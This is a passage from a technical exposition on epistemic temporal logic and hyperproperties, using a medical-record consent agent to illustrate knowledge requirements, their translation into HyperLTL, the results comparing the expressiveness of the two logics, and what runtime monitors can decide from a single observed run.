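Moses notes that the theorem also does not cover asynchronous systems, because actions there are generally not conscious, although variants of the theorem do cover them. Suppose the only trace is {c}{m}{d}{w}{}…, where the patient withdraws consent just after the agent shares the record. Consent is current at step 3, so the system meets G(d → (¬w Since c)). An agent that does not notice empty steps cannot tell step 3 from step 4, when consent is no longer current. So at step 3 it does not know that consent is current, and the version with K_a fails. Past consent is not affected, since P c stays true once the patient has consented.

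The principle extends to chains of actions. Moses shows that if several agents must act in a fixed order, each must know that the agent before it knew, and so on back to the condition for the first action. Suppose the officer archives a record only after the agent has shared it, and the agent shares it only after consent. If each party sees and remembers its own act, then when the officer archives the record, she must know that the agent knows of the consent. A designer can guarantee this nested knowledge by enforcing two trace properties, "no archiving before sharing" and "no sharing before consent".

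Both the principle and the equivalence need a condition that holds every time. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) examines conditions that need only hold with high probability. In its example, Alice may fire only if there is at least a 95% chance that Bob fires with her. She sends him two messages, each of which has a 10% chance of getting lost. Bob replies "Yes" and fires if he receives at least one message, and otherwise replies "No" and does not fire. Alice fires regardless. Bob receives at least one message 99% of the time, so the protocol meets the 95% requirement. But in 0.9% of cases, both messages are lost and Bob's "No" reaches Alice, who then fires although she is certain that he will not.

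Correctness no longer requires the agent to know the condition, or even believe it, each time it acts, but it still constrains the agent's beliefs on average. Zamir and Moses prove, under an independence assumption that appears to hold in most practical cases, that the agent's expected degree of belief in the condition when it acts equals the probability that the condition holds at that point. So if this probability is 1 − ε², then with probability at least 1 − ε the agent believes the condition to degree at least 1 − ε when it acts. For example, if an agent has consent 99% of the times it shares (ε = 0.1), it must be at least 90% sure of that consent in at least 90% of those cases.

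Unreliable components can make the absolute requirement unattainable. *Byzantine* agents may deviate from their protocols in any way. *Communication Modalities* (2024) points out that anyone who receives a message in a system with such agents has to consider that the sender may be faulty. According to *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), agents in these systems can never know simple preconditions, such as that an event occurred. For a consent agent that relies on a possibly Byzantine clerk, every confirmation is like the one in System 3. By the principle, if such an agent ever shares a record, it shares one without consent on some trace. The specifier has to weaken the requirement or find a source of evidence that cannot fail in this way.

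### Judging one run still takes the other traces

The two requirements are equivalent for whole systems but not for a single run. In System 3, the run t1 satisfies G(d → P c) but not G(d → K_a P c). The proof fails for t1 because it relies on every trace that the agent cannot distinguish from t1 also satisfying the plain rule, and t2 does not. A run that satisfies the plain rule can fail the knows-that requirement only if another trace in the system, with the same observations, contains a sharing without consent.

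One can therefore test whether a system is correct by checking each trace against G(d → P c), without reasoning about knowledge. But the answer to a patient's complaint about the sharing on t1 still depends on whether t2 was possible.

The same contrast appears in its simplest form in an exercise from Bollig, which states that a system meets φ if and only if it meets K_a φ. If φ holds at step 1 of every trace, it holds at step 1 of every trace the agent considers possible, so the agent knows φ. This equivalence does not hold for a single run. At step 1 of t1 in System 3, ¬d W c is true of the trace, but the agent does not know this because the run might still turn out to be t2.

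### Safety and liveness for sets of traces

The requirements that are not trace properties differ in what evidence can show a violation. Clarkson and Schneider classify them by extending the older notions of safety and liveness. A safety property of traces forbids a "bad thing" that appears in a finite prefix and that no later event can fix. For example, G(d → P c) is a safety property, and the prefix {}{m}{d} violates it. A liveness property requires a "good thing" that remains possible whatever has happened so far, such as an eventual response to a request.

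For hyperproperties, the bad thing is a finite set of finite prefixes. A system extends such a set M if each prefix in M is the beginning of some trace in the system. The system may also contain other traces.

- H is a *safety hyperproperty* if every system that violates H extends some finite set M such that all systems extending M violate H.
- H is a *k-safety hyperproperty* if, in addition, M never needs more than k prefixes.
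- H is a *liveness hyperproperty* if every finite set M has an extension that meets H.

The 1-safety hyperproperties correspond exactly to the safety properties of traces. The table classifies the five forms, with detection in two versions. The examples use a deadline of D = 1 and assume that the agent does not see w or s but sees at least one other proposition.

| Requirement | Class | Prefixes that prove a violation |
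|---|---|---|
| Knows-that | 1-safety | {}{m}{d} |
| Knows-whether | 2-safety | {c}{m}{d} and {}{m}{d} |
| Third-party | 2-safety | {c}{m}{d} and {}{m}{} |
| Detection within D steps | 2-safety | {c}{w}{} and {c}{}{} |
| Detection with no deadline | liveness | no finite set is enough |
| Ignorance | liveness | no finite set is enough |

Knows-whether requires two prefixes because the agent is uncertain between two traces that look the same to it but differ on whether there is consent. The agent shares the record at step 3 without knowing which trace it is on, and nothing else in the system or later in the two traces can change that. In the third-party case, one prefix contains the sharing, and the other is a trace without consent that the officer cannot rule out.

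If an agent must detect a withdrawal within D steps, a violation means that it does not know of the withdrawal at any step from the withdrawal to the deadline. For an agent with perfect recall, one alternative trace is enough to show a violation, provided that it contains no withdrawal and looks the same to the agent up to the deadline. Such an agent never loses the knowledge that a withdrawal happened, so if it lacks this knowledge at the deadline, it lacked it at every earlier step. A memoryless agent can lose the knowledge, so showing a violation may take as many as D + 2 prefixes, one with the withdrawal and one alternative for each of the D + 1 steps.

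Even with perfect recall, it can take more than two prefixes to show that some requirements are violated. Suppose a guardian may also give consent, and the officer must know that the patient consented or know that the guardian did. Showing a violation can take three prefixes: one where both have consented and the agent then shares the record, one where only the patient has consented and nobody shares anything, and one where only the guardian has consented and nobody shares anything. Any two of these are compatible with the requirement. Clarkson and Schneider also describe a safety hyperproperty for which the number of prefixes has no upper limit. In their example, a secret is split into any number of shares, and the system must not output all of them over the full set of its executions.

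Clarkson and Schneider prove that checking a k-safety hyperproperty of a system S amounts to checking an ordinary safety property of its k-fold product, each trace of which consists of k traces of S running side by side. For knows-whether, the bad thing in the product S × S is a pair of traces on which the agent has made the same observations so far, with a sharing at the current step and consent on only one of the two traces. System 3 has nine pairs of traces, and (t1, t2) contains the bad thing at step 3. System 1 has four pairs, and none contains it, because the observations on t1 and t3 already differ at step 2.

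Ignorance requirements cannot be reduced in this way. Clarkson and Schneider show that every safety hyperproperty is closed under subsets, so the counterexample from the closure test rules out k-safety for every k. The requirement is a liveness hyperproperty, because the set of all traces extends any finite set of prefixes and meets the requirement. For example, when consent is the secret, System 1 violates the requirement and System 3 meets it. Both systems contain the prefixes of t1 and t3, so observing those prefixes cannot prove a violation.

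G ¬K_a P s is a liveness hyperproperty, although it means that something never happens and such requirements are usually safety properties. The good thing it requires is the existence of another trace on which the secret event did not happen. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) explains that a requirement of the form "for every trace there is a matching trace" is a liveness hyperproperty because one can always add more witness traces. The paper distinguishes this from liveness over time, since a requirement can have either without the other. Noninference, a security policy that Clarkson and colleagues discuss, has the same form. It requires that for every trace there is another that looks the same to users with low clearance and contains no secret inputs.

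Engineers who study partially observed systems call detection *diagnosability* and ignorance *opacity*. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhao, Yin and Li, 2022) verifies both with one method, HyperLTL model checking, which starts from a model of the system. Someone who has only recorded prefixes can prove a missed withdrawal only if the detection requirement sets a deadline. Without one, any finite set of prefixes can be extended to a system that meets the requirement. One can continue each prefix with empty steps until all have the same length, and then let the agent receive a notice on exactly those traces that contain a withdrawal. The agent then learns of every withdrawal, however late.

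## Translating the requirement into HyperLTL

A specifier who writes K_a P c names only one trace, and the other traces come from the definition of K_a. In HyperLTL, a logic introduced by Clarkson and colleagues, the specifier names every trace being compared. Model checkers and monitors for hyperproperties commonly take HyperLTL formulas as input, so a specifier who wants to use them has to translate the requirement first. The translation is short for the five consent requirements but longer for an arbitrary formula, where it works only under an assumption that is easy to overlook.

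### Syntax and semantics

A HyperLTL formula starts with quantifiers over traces and continues with an LTL formula in which every proposition carries the name of a trace:

ψ ::= ∃π. ψ | ∀π. ψ | φ

φ ::= p_π | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here π is a trace variable, and p_π means that p holds now on the trace that π stands for. An assignment Π maps each variable to a trace.

| Formula | Holds at step k under Π in system S if |
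|---|---|
| ∃π. ψ | ψ holds at step k for at least one choice of π from S |
| ∀π. ψ | ψ holds at step k for every choice of π from S |
| p_π | p is in the k-th set of the trace Π(π) |

The other operators, including the abbreviations F, G and W, work as in LTL. A system meets a formula if the formula holds at step 1. All the traces advance together, one step at a time, and two variables may stand for the same trace. For example, ∀π ∀π′. G(m_π ↔ m_π′) means that the confirmation arrives at the same steps on every trace. The system {t1, t2} meets this formula, but System 1 does not, because t1 and t3 differ at step 2.

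Nearly all the difficulty of the translation comes from a difference in the order of evaluation. A HyperLTL formula has all its quantifiers at the front, so the traces are chosen before the formula is evaluated over time. Evaluating G(d → K_a P c) starts instead at a step where the agent shares the record, and then considers the traces that fit what the agent has seen by that step.

The abbreviation E_a means that π and π′ agree at the current step on everything agent a sees. For the consent agent, who sees m and d, it stands for (m_π ↔ m_π′) ∧ (d_π ↔ d_π′). HyperLTL has no past operators, so it cannot express P c directly. Instead, the specifier can add a proposition g to the model, which becomes true when the patient consents and stays true. With g added, t1 is {c, g}{m, g}{d, g}{g}…, while t2 and t3 stay the same. No agent sees g, so adding it changes nobody's knowledge.

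| Requirement | HyperLTL formula | Correct for |
|---|---|---|
| Knows-that (agent sees d) | ∀π. G(d_π → g_π) | every system |
| Knows-whether | ∀π ∀π′. (d_π → (g_π ↔ g_π′)) W ¬E_a | every system |
| Third-party | ∀π ∀π′. (d_π → g_π′) W ¬E_u | every system |
| Detection | ∀π ∀π′. (F w_π ∧ G E_a) → F w_π′ | finite-state systems |
| Ignorance | ∀π ∃π′. G(E_a ∧ ¬s_π′) | finite-state systems |

### Knowledge at every sharing

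The knows-that requirement needs only one trace variable. A system meets it exactly when every trace satisfies G(d → P c), and the formula in the table is that condition with g in place of P c. Only System 1 of the three meets it, because t2 has d without g at step 3.

For knows-whether, suppose the agent shares the record at step k of a trace π. The agent knows whether the patient consented if g has the same value at step k on every trace π′ that looks the same to it up to step k. Since π is itself one of these traces, it is enough to compare each π′ with π. The formula therefore has to enforce d_π → (g_π ↔ g_π′) at every step up to which the two traces have looked the same, and at no later step. The operator W does this because, if E_a first fails at step j, "φ W ¬E_a" requires φ at steps 1 to j−1 and nothing afterwards.

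| Traces compared | First step where E_a fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| t1 and t2 | never | violated at step 3, where t1 has d and g but t2 lacks g |
| t1 and t3 | step 2 | holds, since nobody shares at step 1 |
| t2 and t3 | step 2 | holds, since nobody shares at step 1 |

System 1 contains only the pair in the second row and System 2 contains only the pair in the third, so both meet the requirement. System 3 contains all three pairs and violates it. A trace compared with itself cannot violate this formula, because g has the same value on both sides.

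Two small changes to the formula would make it wrong. The first is replacing W with U, which would require every two traces to look different to the agent eventually. This includes a trace paired with itself, so no system with any traces could pass. The second is comparing whole traces, as in ∀π ∀π′. G E_a → G(d_π → (g_π ↔ g_π′)). Suppose a system has two traces, t1 and {}{m}{d}{n}{}…, where n is a notice to the agent that the confirmation was false. The agent shares the record at step 3 without knowing whether the patient consented. But the faulty formula excludes the pair because the traces differ at step 4, so the system passes based on something the agent learns only after sharing the record.

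The third-party formula has the same structure, but it compares what the officer sees and requires g on π′ rather than equal values. Here it matters that π and π′ may be the same trace. In System 2, comparing t2 with itself reveals the violation, since t2 has d but not g at step 3. In the system {t1, t4}, where t4 has a false confirmation but no sharing, comparing t1 with itself reveals no violation. The violation appears when π is t1 and π′ is t4, which the officer cannot tell apart. System 1 satisfies the formula because the officer can tell t1 from t3 at step 2.

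The same pattern covers several variants.

- The agent must know of the consent one step before it shares: ∀π ∀π′. ¬d_π ∧ ((X d_π → g_π′) W ¬E_a). The part ¬d_π rules out sharing at step 1, which has no earlier step.
- The officer has no memory but knows what step it is: ∀π ∀π′. G((E_u ∧ d_π) → g_π′). System 1 violates this formula, because t1 and t3 look the same to her at step 3.
- The officer must know that the patient consented or know that the guardian did. This takes three traces. With g1 and g2 for the two consents, E_u for the comparison of π with π′ and E_u″ for that of π with π″, the formula is ∀π ∀π′ ∀π″. (d_π → (g1_π′ ∨ g2_π″)) W ¬(E_u ∧ E_u″).

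In each of these formulas except the memoryless one, the number of variables equals the number of prefixes that may be needed to show a violation.

These translations are correct for every system because they use only universal quantification over steps and traces. "At every step, on every indistinguishable trace" means the same as "on every trace, at every step up to which it is indistinguishable", so the quantifier over π′ can move to the front.

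### Detection and ignorance

For the other two requirements, moving the quantifier changes the meaning. Detection requires that after a withdrawal there is a single step by which every trace without a withdrawal looks different. The HyperLTL formula requires only that each such trace looks different at some step, and that step can vary between traces. Ignorance requires that at every step some trace without the secret event still fits the agent's observations, and this can be a different trace at each step, whereas the HyperLTL formula requires the same trace to fit at every step.

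A system can violate a requirement yet satisfy its HyperLTL formula, or the reverse. Suppose that if the patient does not withdraw consent, the agent sees a message h after a finite but unbounded number of steps. The traces are {c}{w}{}{}…, where the patient withdraws and no message comes, and {c}{}{h}{}…, {c}{}{}{h}{}… and so on. On the first trace the agent never learns of the withdrawal, because at every step the message might still arrive. The system therefore violates the detection requirement. But it satisfies the HyperLTL formula for detection, because each of the other traces looks different to the agent from the first once its message arrives. If the withdrawal is instead a secret the agent must not learn, the system meets the ignorance requirement but violates the HyperLTL formula, because no single trace without a withdrawal looks like the first trace for ever.

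Neither error can occur in a finite-state system. A finite Kripke structure is a finite set of states, each labelled with the propositions that hold there, and arrows from each state to its possible next states. Its traces are the label sequences along its infinite paths. (Clarkson and colleagues allow only one initial state, so a modeller would have to give the consent systems a blank opening step or allow several initial states.) A finite structure that can delay the message by any number of steps can also delay it for ever, so it has the trace {c}{}{}…, which is missing from the example.

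The general argument uses König's lemma, which states that an infinite tree in which every node has finitely many children contains an infinite path. Suppose that a withdrawal happens on a trace t and the agent never learns of it. Then for every k there is a path through the structure whose first k steps look like t to the agent and contain no withdrawal. These initial segments form an infinite tree, and each node has finitely many children because the structure has finitely many states. By the lemma, there is an infinite path that always looks like t to the agent and never contains a withdrawal. That path and t violate the HyperLTL formula. The converse holds in every system, because if the agent knows of the withdrawal at some step, every trace that has looked like t up to that step contains one. For ignorance, the same argument shows that if there is an alternative trace for each k, there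 is a single alternative that works for all k.

The ignorance formula gives the expected results on the three systems when consent is the secret. It fails in System 1 because only t1 looks like t1, and t1 contains consent. It holds in System 3 because t2 can serve as the alternative for t1, and t2 and t3 can each serve as their own alternative. System 2 passes in the same way. The detection formula holds trivially in all three systems because nobody withdraws. It fails in the system with the traces {c}{w}{}… and {c}{}{}… if the agent sees nothing on either.

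Finite-state systems have another advantage for detection. If a structure has N states and the agent eventually learns of every withdrawal, it does so within N² steps. To see why, suppose that a trace with a withdrawal and one without still look the same N² steps after the withdrawal. From the withdrawal on, the two paths have gone through N² + 1 pairs of states, so some pair has occurred twice. Repeating the stretch between the two occurrences for ever produces two traces that the agent can never distinguish, only one of which contains a withdrawal. Detection without a deadline therefore implies some deadline in a finite-state system, although N² steps may be far too many in practice. A specifier who needs a particular deadline D can write

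∀π ∀π′. ¬((E_a ∧ ¬w_π′) U (w_π ∧ G≤D (E_a ∧ ¬w_π′))),

where G≤D φ means that φ holds now and for the next D steps. This formula is correct for every system, finite-state or not, if the agent has perfect recall.

### Replacing any knowledge operator

The five translations each depend on the form of the requirement. Clarkson and colleagues also give a general method, which removes the knowledge operators from any formula one at a time. Its main idea is to use extra traces as notepads. Take two propositions, q and b, that do not occur in the system, and let the quantifiers range over the system's traces with every possible pattern of q and b added. A quantifier can then choose a trace merely for its pattern of q or b and ignore everything else on it. (Clarkson and colleagues call these markers u and t, letters that already stand for the officer and for traces here.)

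The version below follows Rabe (2016), in *A Temporal Logic Approach to Information-flow Control*. The example is the third-party requirement, G(d → K_u g).

1. Put ∀π in front and attach π to the propositions. Push every negation inwards until it stands directly before a proposition or a knowledge operator.
2. Add ∃π_q and replace K_u g by q on that trace. The pattern of q marks the steps at which the officer is claimed to know g. The formula becomes G(d_π → q), so q must hold at every sharing.
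3. Add ∀π_b. The pattern of b marks a prefix. Only patterns in which b holds from step 1 up to some step where q holds, and never again, matter. The formula b U (b ∧ q ∧ X G ¬b) selects them.
4. Add ∀π′ for the alternative trace. If π′ looks like π to the officer at every step where b holds, then g must hold on π′ at the last of these steps.
5. Repeat for any other knowledge operator. If it was nested inside the first one, it now applies to π′ rather than π.

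The result, with q and b short for q on π_q and b on π_b, is

∀π ∃π_q ∀π_b ∀π′. G(d_π → q) ∧ (((b U (b ∧ q ∧ X G ¬b)) ∧ G(b → E_u)) → G((b ∧ X ¬b) → g_π′)).

When π is t1 in System 1, d holds at step 3, so q must hold there. The safest choice is to make q false at every other step, so that only the prefix from step 1 to step 3 matters. No other trace looks like t1 to the officer over those steps, and g holds on t1 at step 3, so the formula is satisfied. On t3 nobody shares anything, so q can be false everywhere. In System 3, t2 also looks like t1 to the officer for three steps, and g is false on t2, so no choice of q satisfies the formula.

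If the knowledge operator is negated, q marks steps at which the officer does not know, and ∃π′ replaces ∀π′. Each marked prefix must then have an alternative that looks the same throughout the prefix but on which the fact is false at the prefix's last step. For the ignorance requirement, this translation gives a formula that is also correct for infinite-state systems, including the one with the late message, because each prefix can have its own alternative.

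Copying the formulas from the original proof is risky because one of them does not match its explanation. In the preprint by Clarkson and colleagues, the formula for a knowledge operator without a negation restricts the prefix marker by "b or G ¬b". But they describe a marker that is true at first and then false for good, which is "b U G ¬b". Their formula for the negated case uses the "until", and so does the formula for both cases in a forerunner of the paper, by Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez (2013). The conference version by Clarkson and colleagues can't be used to check the formula, since it leaves the proof to the technical report.

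The misprint changes verdicts. With "or", b may hold at steps 1 and 3 but not at step 2. The formula then compares t1 with t3 only at steps 1 and 3, where they look the same to the officer, and skips step 2, where the confirmation reached her. Because g is false on t3, System 1 would fail the check for the third-party requirement even though it meets that requirement.

The negated case has a different fault, which this time also appears in the forerunner. As printed, the formula must hold for every marker that satisfies "b U G ¬b", and for each one it requires a step at which b and q hold and the fact fails on the alternative. A marker that is false everywhere satisfies "b U G ¬b" but has no such step, so no system with any traces could satisfy the formula. Rabe's later version avoids this because it considers only prefixes that end at a step where q holds. The theorem is unaffected, but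 an implementation should use Rabe's version.

Clarkson and colleagues extend the method to agents who do not notice every step. They assume that the system can pause at any point and the trace records each pause. The formula can then insert pauses into two traces so that the agent's observations change at the same steps in both, and compare the traces step by step. Their asynchronous agent merges repeated observations, whereas Bollig's misses only steps at which it sees nothing. If a confirmation arrives at two steps in a row, Clarkson's agent cannot tell this from a single confirmation unless something else it sees changes between them.

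The general method should be a last resort. Its formula for the third-party requirement has four quantifiers that switch between ∀ and ∃, while the direct translation has only ∀π ∀π′. Such switches make model checking take much more computation.

### Can HyperLTL express everything that epistemic temporal logic can?

Two published results appear to contradict each other. Clarkson and colleagues prove that for every formula of epistemic temporal logic there is a HyperLTL formula that the same systems satisfy. Bozzelli and colleagues prove that neither logic can express everything the other can, even when restricted to finite-state systems.

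Both results are right because their quantifiers range over different traces. The first result depends on the markers q and b, so its quantifiers must range over traces with freely chosen extra propositions. In the second, they range only over the system's traces, with the propositions those traces already have. Bozzelli and colleagues point this out in a remark. Rabe, who co-wrote the first paper, later states that HyperLTL covers epistemic temporal logic if it has quantifiers over propositions, but not otherwise.

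The formula that separates the logics is ∀ X F K_a ¬p, for an agent that cannot see p. (The symbol ∀ means "on every trace"; a system satisfies an epistemic formula when it holds on every trace, even without the symbol.) Suppose that a clean-up process sees only the clock, and that p means that somebody is using the patient's record. The formula then means that at some step after the first, the process knows that nobody is using the record. Because the process can never rule out any trace, there must be a single step after the first at which p is false on every trace.

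A HyperLTL formula has a fixed number of variables and can compare only that many traces at a step. For example, suppose a system has three traces, with p holding at steps 2, 5, 8… on the first, 3, 6, 9… on the second, and 4, 7, 10… on the third. For any two of these traces, p is false on both at some step after the first, so the system satisfies ∀π ∀π′. X F(¬p_π ∧ ¬p_π′). But at every step after the first, p holds on one of the three traces, so the process never knows that the record is free. A third variable would fix this example, but the new formula would give the wrong result for a similar system with four traces.

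To rule out formulas that mix ∀ and ∃ as well, Bozzelli and colleagues construct, for every n, two finite-state systems that have n + 1 traces each and differ only at one step of one trace. In the first system, p holds on at least one trace at every step after the first. In the second, p holds on no trace at one of those steps, so only the second system satisfies the epistemic formula. Every HyperLTL formula of size less than n has the same truth value on both systems. Such a formula has too few variables to cover every trace, so at least one trace is always left without a variable. Bozzelli and colleagues choose the labels so that, on the traces that do have variables, the changed step looks like nearby steps where p holds only on a trace without one.

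With a marker, the property is easy to express:

∃π_q ∀π′. X F q ∧ G(q → ¬p_π′).

The first quantifier fixes a pattern of q, and with it a time step, before the second quantifier ranges over all the traces, just as the knowledge operator fixes a time before ranging over them.

Detection also has the form "eventually the agent knows", but it avoids this problem because the König argument works for it. A trace with no withdrawal up to step k has none up to any earlier step, so alternatives for later steps are also alternatives for earlier ones. This fails for p, since a trace that has p at step 9 may lack it at step 8. In the example with three traces, the alternative that keeps the process ignorant changes at every step. Facts that stay true once they become true, such as past consent, are therefore easier to translate than facts that can become false again.

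There are also properties that HyperLTL can express and epistemic temporal logic cannot. The witness that Bozzelli and colleagues use is

∃π ∃π′. p_π U (p_π ∧ ¬p_π′ ∧ X G(p_π ↔ p_π′)).

It means that there are two traces and a step such that p has held throughout on the first trace, p fails on the second trace at that step, and p has the same value on both traces at every later step. The knowledge operator compares the pasts of traces. Once it has moved from one trace to another, the rest of the formula can refer only to the new trace, so the formula cannot compare the two futures step by step.

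The gap matters less to a specifier than the word "incomparable" suggests. If a tool allows quantifiers only over the system's own traces, the specifier can add q and b to the model as propositions that no agent sees and that may take any value at any step. A finite model stays finite, and the tool can then handle the general translation.

### Logics that cover both

Clarkson and colleagues observe that past operators would make their encoding much simpler. Bozzelli and colleagues build on this idea by adding past operators to HyperCTL*, a relative of HyperLTL that allows quantifiers inside the formula. On their own, these quantifiers do not help with knowledge, because they can choose only traces that branch off from the current one at the current state. The traces that an agent considers possible may have diverged much earlier, in ways it could not see. The new logic therefore also has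 a general quantifier, here written ∀ᴳ, that can choose any trace of the system at any step.

In this logic the third-party requirement is

∀π. G(d_π → ∀ᴳπ′. (H E_u → P c_π′)),

where H φ means that φ holds now and has held at every earlier step. The formula follows the definition of K_u almost word for word: on every trace that has looked the same to the officer up to now, the patient has consented. It needs neither g nor any markers. Bozzelli and colleagues show that every epistemic formula has such a translation, that two trace variables are always enough, and that the time needed to produce it grows only linearly with the length of the formula. The new logic is strictly more expressive than both HyperCTL* and epistemic temporal logic, and model checking remains possible.

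It can also express distributed knowledge, which is what a group would know if its members pooled their observations. Replacing H E_u with H(E_a ∧ E_u) gives what the agent and the officer would know together. For example, if the agent sees that a form arrived and the officer sees a list of invalid forms, neither can tell alone whether the patient consented, but together they can. No combination of the separate operators K_a and K_u can express distributed knowledge.

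The markers can also be made part of the logic. HyperQPTL is HyperLTL with quantifiers over propositions, so a formula can introduce q and b itself, and Rabe proved that it covers epistemic temporal logic. *The Hierarchy of Hyperlogics* (Coenen and colleagues, 2019) compares it with other logics for sets of traces. One of these, a first-order logic whose variables stand for single positions on traces, is between HyperLTL and HyperQPTL in expressiveness. It has one relation for "earlier on the same trace" and another for "at the same step", so it can express the clean-up property directly: there is a step after the first at which p is false on every trace. First-order logic and LTL are equally expressive on single traces, but this classic result does not carry over to sets of traces. None of these logics can express common knowledge, where everybody knows a fact, everybody knows that everybody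 knows it, and so on. *Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues) expresses it by quantifying over sets of traces.

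## What one observed run can settle when nothing is known about the system

The HyperLTL formula for the third-party requirement compares every pair of traces of a system. A model checker can do that because it has a description of the whole system, but a monitor on a live service has much less information. Damanafshan and Fallah (2022), in *Monitorable hyperproperties of nonterminating systems*, point out that the traces of such a system never end. The monitor therefore normally sees only prefixes of the one trace that is running, but its verdict is supposed to cover the whole system.

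Suppose the monitor observes every proposition, including those hidden from the agent, such as c and w, but has no other information about the system. If it still cannot reach a verdict, better logging of the run will not help.

### When a verdict is sound

Let u be the finite prefix the monitor has seen so far. A system is compatible with u if at least one of its traces begins with u. The monitor may answer false only if every compatible system violates the requirement, and true only if every compatible system meets it. Otherwise it must answer undecided. For a known system, Bollig and colleagues require agreement only among the executions that fit the observations.

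The prefix {c}{m}{d} is compatible with both System 1, which meets the knows-that requirement, and System 3, which violates it, so the monitor must return undecided. Observing more of t1 would not change this verdict, because both systems contain all of t1.

Not knowing which traces a system has is different from knowing that it has all of them, and a monitor that treats the two as the same gives wrong answers about knowledge. Bollig describes classical runtime monitoring as the special case where the model has a single state with a loop for every possible event and therefore produces every trace. This model is harmless for LTL, since whether a trace satisfies an LTL formula does not depend on which other traces exist. But in the system of all traces, as the closure test showed, an agent that cannot see c never knows that the patient consented. A monitor built on this model would return false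 at step 3 of t1, which would be wrong if the real system were System 1. It would also report from the start that the agent will never learn of the consent, which is false in System 1.

### Deleting the knowledge operators

For many requirements, deleting every knowledge operator and monitoring the LTL formula that remains shows whether one run is enough to refute the requirement. The proof below derives this from the definition of K_a and does not rely on a published theorem.

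It covers requirements in which K is never negated. One can check this by replacing each φ → ψ with ¬φ ∨ ψ and pushing all negations inwards as far as possible. K is never negated if no negation then stands directly in front of a knowledge operator. The ignorance requirement fails this check and the other four forms pass. Knows-whether passes because the negation in K_a ¬P c is inside the operator.

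Like the closure test, the proof relies on the fact that an agent in a one-trace system knows everything that is true. So the system {t} meets a requirement φ exactly when the trace t satisfies φ⁻, the formula left after deleting every K from φ.

Next, adding traces can only remove knowledge. Let S′ be a system that contains all the traces of S, let t be a trace of S, and let φ be a formula in which K is never negated. The claim is that if φ holds at step k of t in S′, it also holds there in S. The proof builds φ up from its parts:

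- A proposition or a negated proposition depends only on t, so it has the same truth value in both systems.
- "And", "or" and the temporal operators never become false because one of their parts becomes true. If the claim is right for the parts, it is therefore right for the whole.
- Suppose that K_a ψ holds at step k of t in S′. Then ψ holds in S′ at step k of every trace of S′ that looks like t to the agent. These include all the traces of S that look like t. By the claim for ψ, ψ holds on them in S as well, so K_a ψ holds in S.

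The reverse direction is the useful one. If some of a system's traces violate the requirement when treated as a system by themselves, then the whole system violates it. The closure test used this for knowledge of plain facts, such as P c, and the proof extends it to nested knowledge, such as K_a K_u P c.

Together, the two results show that one run u refutes φ exactly when it refutes φ⁻. Suppose first that u refutes φ⁻, meaning that every continuation of u violates φ⁻. Any system compatible with u contains some continuation t of u. Since t violates φ⁻, the system {t} violates φ, and so does the larger system that contains it. Hence u refutes φ. Now suppose that some continuation t of u satisfies φ⁻. Then {t} is a compatible system that satisfies φ, so u does not refute φ.

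An observed run u can confirm a requirement φ only if every system meets φ, in which case no monitor is needed. Suppose that at least one system violates φ. Adding any continuation of u to that system gives a system that is compatible with u and still violates φ, so u does not confirm φ. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) proves a similar result for terminating traces and requirements that quantify universally over them. If any observation guarantees such a requirement, then every system satisfies it, even though an observation in that setting may contain many traces.

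One can build the monitor from an ordinary three-valued LTL monitor for φ⁻ by changing every true verdict to undecided. A false verdict applies to both the system and the observed run.

### The five requirements

The table applies these results to the five forms. The agent sees m and d, the officer sees only m, and the secret in the ignorance requirement is the consent. The last column gives two systems that contain the same trace. The requirement holds in one and fails in the other, so no prefix of that trace can settle whether it holds.

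| Requirement | With K deleted | Can one run refute it? | Can one run confirm it? | Two systems that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows-that | G(d → P c) | yes, by sharing without consent (t2, step 3) | no | with t1: System 1 meets it, System 3 violates it |
| Third-party | G(d → P c) | yes, by sharing without consent (t2, step 3) | no | with t1: System 1 meets it, System 3 violates it |
| Knows-whether | true on every trace | no | no | with t2: System 2 meets it, System 3 violates it |
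| Detection | true on every trace | no | no | with t1: System 1 meets it, a larger system violates it |
| Ignorance | G ¬P c | no | no | with t1: System 3 meets it, System 1 violates it |

The sharing on t2 refutes both the knows-that and the third-party requirement. The patient had not consented, and nobody can know something false, so neither the agent nor the officer knew of any consent. The third-party requirement is much stricter than the plain rule about events, but one run can reveal only those violations that also break the plain rule. In System 3, for example, the officer does not know of the consent when the agent shares the record on t1, and no log of t1 can show this.

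An auditor who reads {}{m}{d} sees that a record was shared without consent, but this does not refute knows-whether. The agent may have known that there was no consent, as in System 2, which would meet the requirement.

Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb give an example with the same structure in *If At First You Don't Succeed*. In its starting state, a server must be unable to receive a query, unable to close the connection, or both. A run can start with only one of these actions, so it can disprove only one half of this disjunction. Knows-whether is also a disjunction, since the agent must know either that there was consent or that there was none. A run with consent rules out the second alternative, and a run without consent rules out the first.

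For detection, a monitor that observes a withdrawal followed by a thousand steps of silence cannot establish a violation. Every trace of the system might contain a withdrawal at that same step, in which case the agent would know about it without receiving any message. Adding a deadline does not change this, because the agent in such a system would know of the withdrawal as soon as it happened. The larger system in the last column is System 1 with the closure test's two traces added, {c}{w}{}… and {c}{}{}…. The agent can never tell these two traces apart.

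Small changes to a formula can change which runs refute it. The version for current consent, G(d → K_a(¬w Since c)), becomes G(d → (¬w Since c)). The run {c}{m, w}{d} refutes this version but not the version for past consent. The version that requires knowledge one step before the sharing, G(d → Y K_a P c), becomes G(d → Y P c). A run with both consent and sharing at its first step refutes it, because there was no earlier step at which the agent could have known.

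### Requirements with a negated K

The deletion test does not work for the ignorance requirement. Deletion turns the requirement into G ¬P c, which is false on t1 from step 1, so under the test t1 would refute the requirement. But System 3 contains t1 and meets the requirement. The test fails because adding traces to a system can repair a violation of this kind.

No other run refutes the ignorance requirement either, because it is a liveness hyperproperty. No run confirms it, because after any prefix u the patient might consent at the next step, and if the system contains only that one trace, the agent will then know of the consent.

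This last argument works only if the requirement has no time limit. Suppose instead that the agent must not know of the consent during the first three steps, and that it sees nothing. The first three steps of t3 then confirm the requirement for the whole system, because the patient has not consented on t3 and the agent cannot tell t3 from any other trace the system might contain during these steps. If the agent can see even one proposition, these steps no longer confirm the requirement. With m visible, for example, the system might also contain {c, m}{}{}…, on which the agent sees a message at step 1 and immediately knows that the patient consented.

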